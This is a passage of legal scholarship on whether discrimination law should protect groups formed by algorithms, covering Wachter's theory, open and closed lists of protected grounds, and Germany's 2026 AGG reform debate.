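She does not argue that every use of an artificially immutable criterion is wrong. A university may select students by intelligence even though they cannot choose their intelligence. The organisation using the criterion would have to justify it, and whether the justification succeeds would depend on the context.

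### Objections and replies

Many scholars give discrimination law a narrower purpose than the one in Wachter's first step. Tarunabh Khaitan, for example, thinks the law should reduce substantial and lasting disadvantage between certain groups. On that view, a refused loan may be a serious harm but not one that discrimination law exists to prevent. People whom one bank rejects for fast scrolling share no identity or history. They can also try another bank with different software, whereas a Roma applicant may meet the same prejudice there.

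Wachter can reply that members of a protected group need not feel that they belong together, which Khaitan accepts. The argument about going to another bank also assumes that the next bank uses a different system. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2021 that an isolated arbitrary decision is not usually morally wrong, but that large-scale arbitrariness needs a justification because it can systematically exclude the same people. If most banks bought their scores from one company, a fast scroller might be unable to borrow anywhere. This reply strengthens Wachter's argument, but only for systems that many organisations use or that one dominant organisation controls.

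Wachter's second step treats not knowing about a criterion much like being unable to change it. Applicants who learn that a lender prefers one browser can switch in a minute, so the right to an explanation recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might be all they need. Her point about control is stronger for eye movements, which are harder to change. A criterion that people can easily control may become useless once it is public. If a bank announced that it favoured applicants who used capital letters, everyone would use them. Requiring criteria to be public and easy to control would therefore end some of these practices. Few people would object to losing the rule about capital letters, but unusual data might help some applicants who have no credit history.

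Almost any classification could count as artificially immutable. A model with hundreds of inputs is opaque to nearly everyone, but so is a human interviewer's hunch, which may also be vague and change from day to day. Wachter regards immutability as a matter of degree, but does not say how much opacity or instability is too much. She can fairly reply that calling a criterion immutable only requires the organisation to give reasons. But that turns the theory into a general duty to justify important automated decisions, in which the groups themselves matter very little.

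She argues that relevance cannot determine which groups the law protects, because software can find a correlation between almost any characteristic and any outcome. Yet the right to reasonable inferences that she proposes requires organisations to show that their conclusions are relevant. She avoids a contradiction by also requiring those conclusions to be reliable and ethically acceptable, but a judge would then have to decide what is acceptable without a list of grounds as a guide.

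Claimants would also need someone to compare themselves with, which is difficult if the groups change every week. Discrimination law can sometimes do without a comparator. In *Dekker*, the EU Court of Justice found sex discrimination against a pregnant applicant although no man had applied for the job. The Canadian philosopher Sophia Moreau goes further and argues that everyone is entitled to certain freedoms, however much freedom other people have. But the Court's reasoning in *Dekker* relied on the close tie between pregnancy and sex, and no similar reasoning is available for a group defined by a pattern of clicks.

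Other branches of law may suit these cases better. Under a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 2026, lenders must assess applicants on relevant information about their finances and may not use data from social networks. Lenders therefore can't judge applicants by their Facebook friends, whether or not friendship is a protected ground. EU consumer law also requires online sellers to disclose when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, although they do not have to explain how. Data protection authorities can ask whether an organisation needed the data, as the Dutch authority did in the childcare benefits case.

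For a well-known practice such as credit scoring, a specific rule seems more useful than Wachter's theory, because lenders know what they may not do and applicants do not have to argue about immutability. But legislators usually write such rules after a practice has become common. A general right would at least give people an argument against a practice no one has regulated yet. Discrimination law could also give them help from an equality body and shift the burden of proof.

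### Open, closed and hybrid systems

Wachter's proposal would be hard to apply under the EU equality directives, whose lists of grounds are closed. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, claimed that his local authority had dismissed him because of his weight. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held in his case that EU employment law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination. Obesity could count as a disability, but only if it created a long-term obstacle to working life.

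Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare ways of designing discrimination law. They look at both the list of grounds and the exemptions, meaning the circumstances in which unequal treatment is lawful. A closed set of exemptions allows only exceptions the legislature has written down, such as a genuine job requirement. An open system allows any objective and reasonable justification. A semi-closed set gives examples but lets courts accept similar reasons.

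| System | Grounds | Exemptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | No list | Open | Article 20 of the EU Charter ("everyone is equal before the law") |
| Fully closed | Closed | Closed | Most EU directives, for direct discrimination |
| Hybrid | Semi-closed | Open | Article 14 of the ECHR, Article 21 of the EU Charter |
| Hybrid | Closed | Open | Most EU directives, for indirect discrimination |
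| Hybrid | Closed | Semi-closed | EU employment directive, for age |
| Hybrid | Semi-closed | Semi-closed | None in EU discrimination law |

Closed lists have advantages. Employers and companies can see in advance what the law forbids, and an elected legislature makes the difficult choices about which grounds to include. By listing a ground, the legislature also makes a symbolic statement that society rejects that kind of discrimination.

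The main disadvantage is that legislators cannot foresee every case. Suppose a religious employer rejects a lesbian Muslim applicant. An exemption that allows the employer to prefer people of its own faith may not fit a decision that also concerned her sexual orientation. Courts and equality bodies sometimes avoid the limits of a closed list by reclassifying the case, which makes a closed system less certain than it seems. When Dutch blood banks refused donations from sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, the law had no exemption for public health. The Equal Treatment Commission decided that the rule concerned sexual behaviour rather than orientation, and treated it as indirect discrimination, which the blood banks could justify with any good reason.

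In theory, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a semi-closed list of grounds with a semi-closed list of exemptions. The listed examples would guide companies and judges, the legislature would keep an important role, and courts could still respond to new forms of discrimination. For automated decisions, they keep the semi-closed list of grounds but choose open exemptions. They doubt that anyone could write useful example exemptions for all the uses of software, which include setting prices, selecting job applicants, directing police patrols and helping diagnose diseases.

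They advise national legislators to keep their existing specific laws and add a general clause as a safety net. The clause would be similar to Article 14 but would bind companies as well as public authorities, and people could rely on it directly in national courts. They advise against a general equality law specifically for AI, and against simply adding grounds to existing closed lists.

A national clause may also be more realistic than an EU one. The treaty provision behind much of the EU's equality legislation covers only the six grounds already in the directives, and requires every government to agree. The EU therefore cannot use that provision to add poverty or browser type as a separate ground.

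The safety net would give companies less legal certainty. The electricity company could probably show that avoiding bad debts was a legitimate aim and that the group it singled out had a higher rate of unpaid bills. But one judge might accept a deposit of €1,000, while another might consider anything above €200 disproportionate. Neither the company nor its customers would know the answer until somebody sued. Case law could eventually settle such questions, but only for disputes that reach court.

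Judges would also have much more discretion over which groups to protect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that a semi-closed list would let a driver challenge the use of her car brand without linking it to sex or ethnic origin. The European Court of Human Rights has read its own semi-closed list more narrowly, and would probably not accept browser type, for example. A new clause requiring judges to compare each ground with the listed examples might therefore exclude some of the people it should help. A clause covering any ground would avoid this problem, but give courts even more discretion and companies even less certainty.

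### With or without a ground

Another option is to rely on existing open lists. Since *D.A. and R.A.*, the benefit-cap case, states have had fewer arguments against unusual grounds under Article 14, and Article 21 of the EU Charter has a semi-closed list too. This option needs no new legislation, and courts can develop it gradually. But both provisions have a limited scope, and a customer of the electricity company might have no claim under either. Even when a provision applies, courts would usually review the difference in treatment leniently, because they are unlikely to regard a car brand or a style of scrolling as a suspect ground.

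A more radical approach is to challenge arbitrary treatment without requiring a protected ground. Courts already do this in some areas. In *Sturgeon* (2009), airline passengers whose flights had arrived very late sought the same compensation as passengers whose flights had been cancelled. The EU Court of Justice found that both groups suffered a similar loss of time, and relied on the principle of equal treatment to extend the compensation to delays of three hours or more. It did not have to decide whether "delayed passenger" was a personal status. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI also did not need a protected ground, because it relied on the right to private life and made no finding of discrimination.

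Reviewing every difference in treatment would create a lot of work for the courts. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention disputes about slightly different taxes for owners of different cars. They also see some value in apparently trivial cases, because a series of them may reveal a pattern that no single case would show. Extending this review to private companies would be harder to justify, since people generally have no legal right to a rational decision from them. Wachter notes that many scholars see no wrong in an employer choosing staff by their purple shoelaces, as long as this does not infringe any other right. Public authorities have less freedom, because the law already forbids them to act irrationally.

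A ban on arbitrary treatment could not replace the lists of grounds, because a criterion can be accurate and still be discriminatory. If arbitrariness had been the only test in *Williams Lecraft*, the case about a police check based on skin colour, Spain might have won with better statistics. The ban would be most useful against criteria that offend nobody's dignity but have no convincing connection with the decision.

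For public authorities, it seems reasonable to combine a general duty to justify distinctions with a stricter test for suspect grounds. A benefits office should have to show that any feature in its fraud score helps predict fraud, and to give much stronger reasons if the feature affects a suspect ground. For companies, specific rules on credit, insurance and hiring would harm legal certainty less than a general duty to justify every distinction.

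### Reform of the lists

Legislators do add grounds, but slowly. Custers found that about half of the EU member states include wealth or social status in the equality provisions of their constitutions. Sexual orientation entered Portugal's constitution in 2004, Sweden's in 2011 and the Netherlands' in 2023, after people in each country had campaigned for gay rights for decades. People whom a bank groups by their mouse movements cannot campaign this way. The additional grounds in the Council of Europe's March 2026 recommendation are also familiar.

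Germany has been debating its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which turned twenty in 2026. Its closed list of grounds consists of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. In 2023 Ferda Ataman, the federal anti-discrimination commissioner, proposed adding nationality, social status and family care responsibilities. The government's draft reform had its first reading in the Bundestag in June 2026 and a public committee hearing on 5 October. It aims to protect people more effectively, make the law easier to enforce and settle open questions of interpretation. According to von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, the draft achieves these aims only in part.

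Much of the criticism concerns enforcement. The draft would give people four months instead of two to make a claim. In *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, Stein (2026) considers this a minor adjustment that misses the main problem, the unequal power of employers and staff. *Schutz mit Lücken*, in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, reports complaints that the reform leaves out important areas and would hardly help people in everyday life.

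*Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"; Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises the draft for omitting discrimination by software. It describes a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its biometric identity check did not recognise him. Facial recognition makes more errors with marginalised groups because the data used to develop it contain too few of their faces.

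The AGG already covers racial discrimination, so the driver does not need a new ground. He needs evidence of how the software performs on other drivers, and two more months to make a claim will not provide it. If the company locked out another driver because of an unusual pattern of clicks, even complete statistics would not give him a claim under the AGG unless he could link the pattern to one of the listed grounds. Adding social status to the list, as Ataman proposed, would not help him. An open-ended clause might, but only if a German judge decided that his pattern of clicks was comparable to race or religion.
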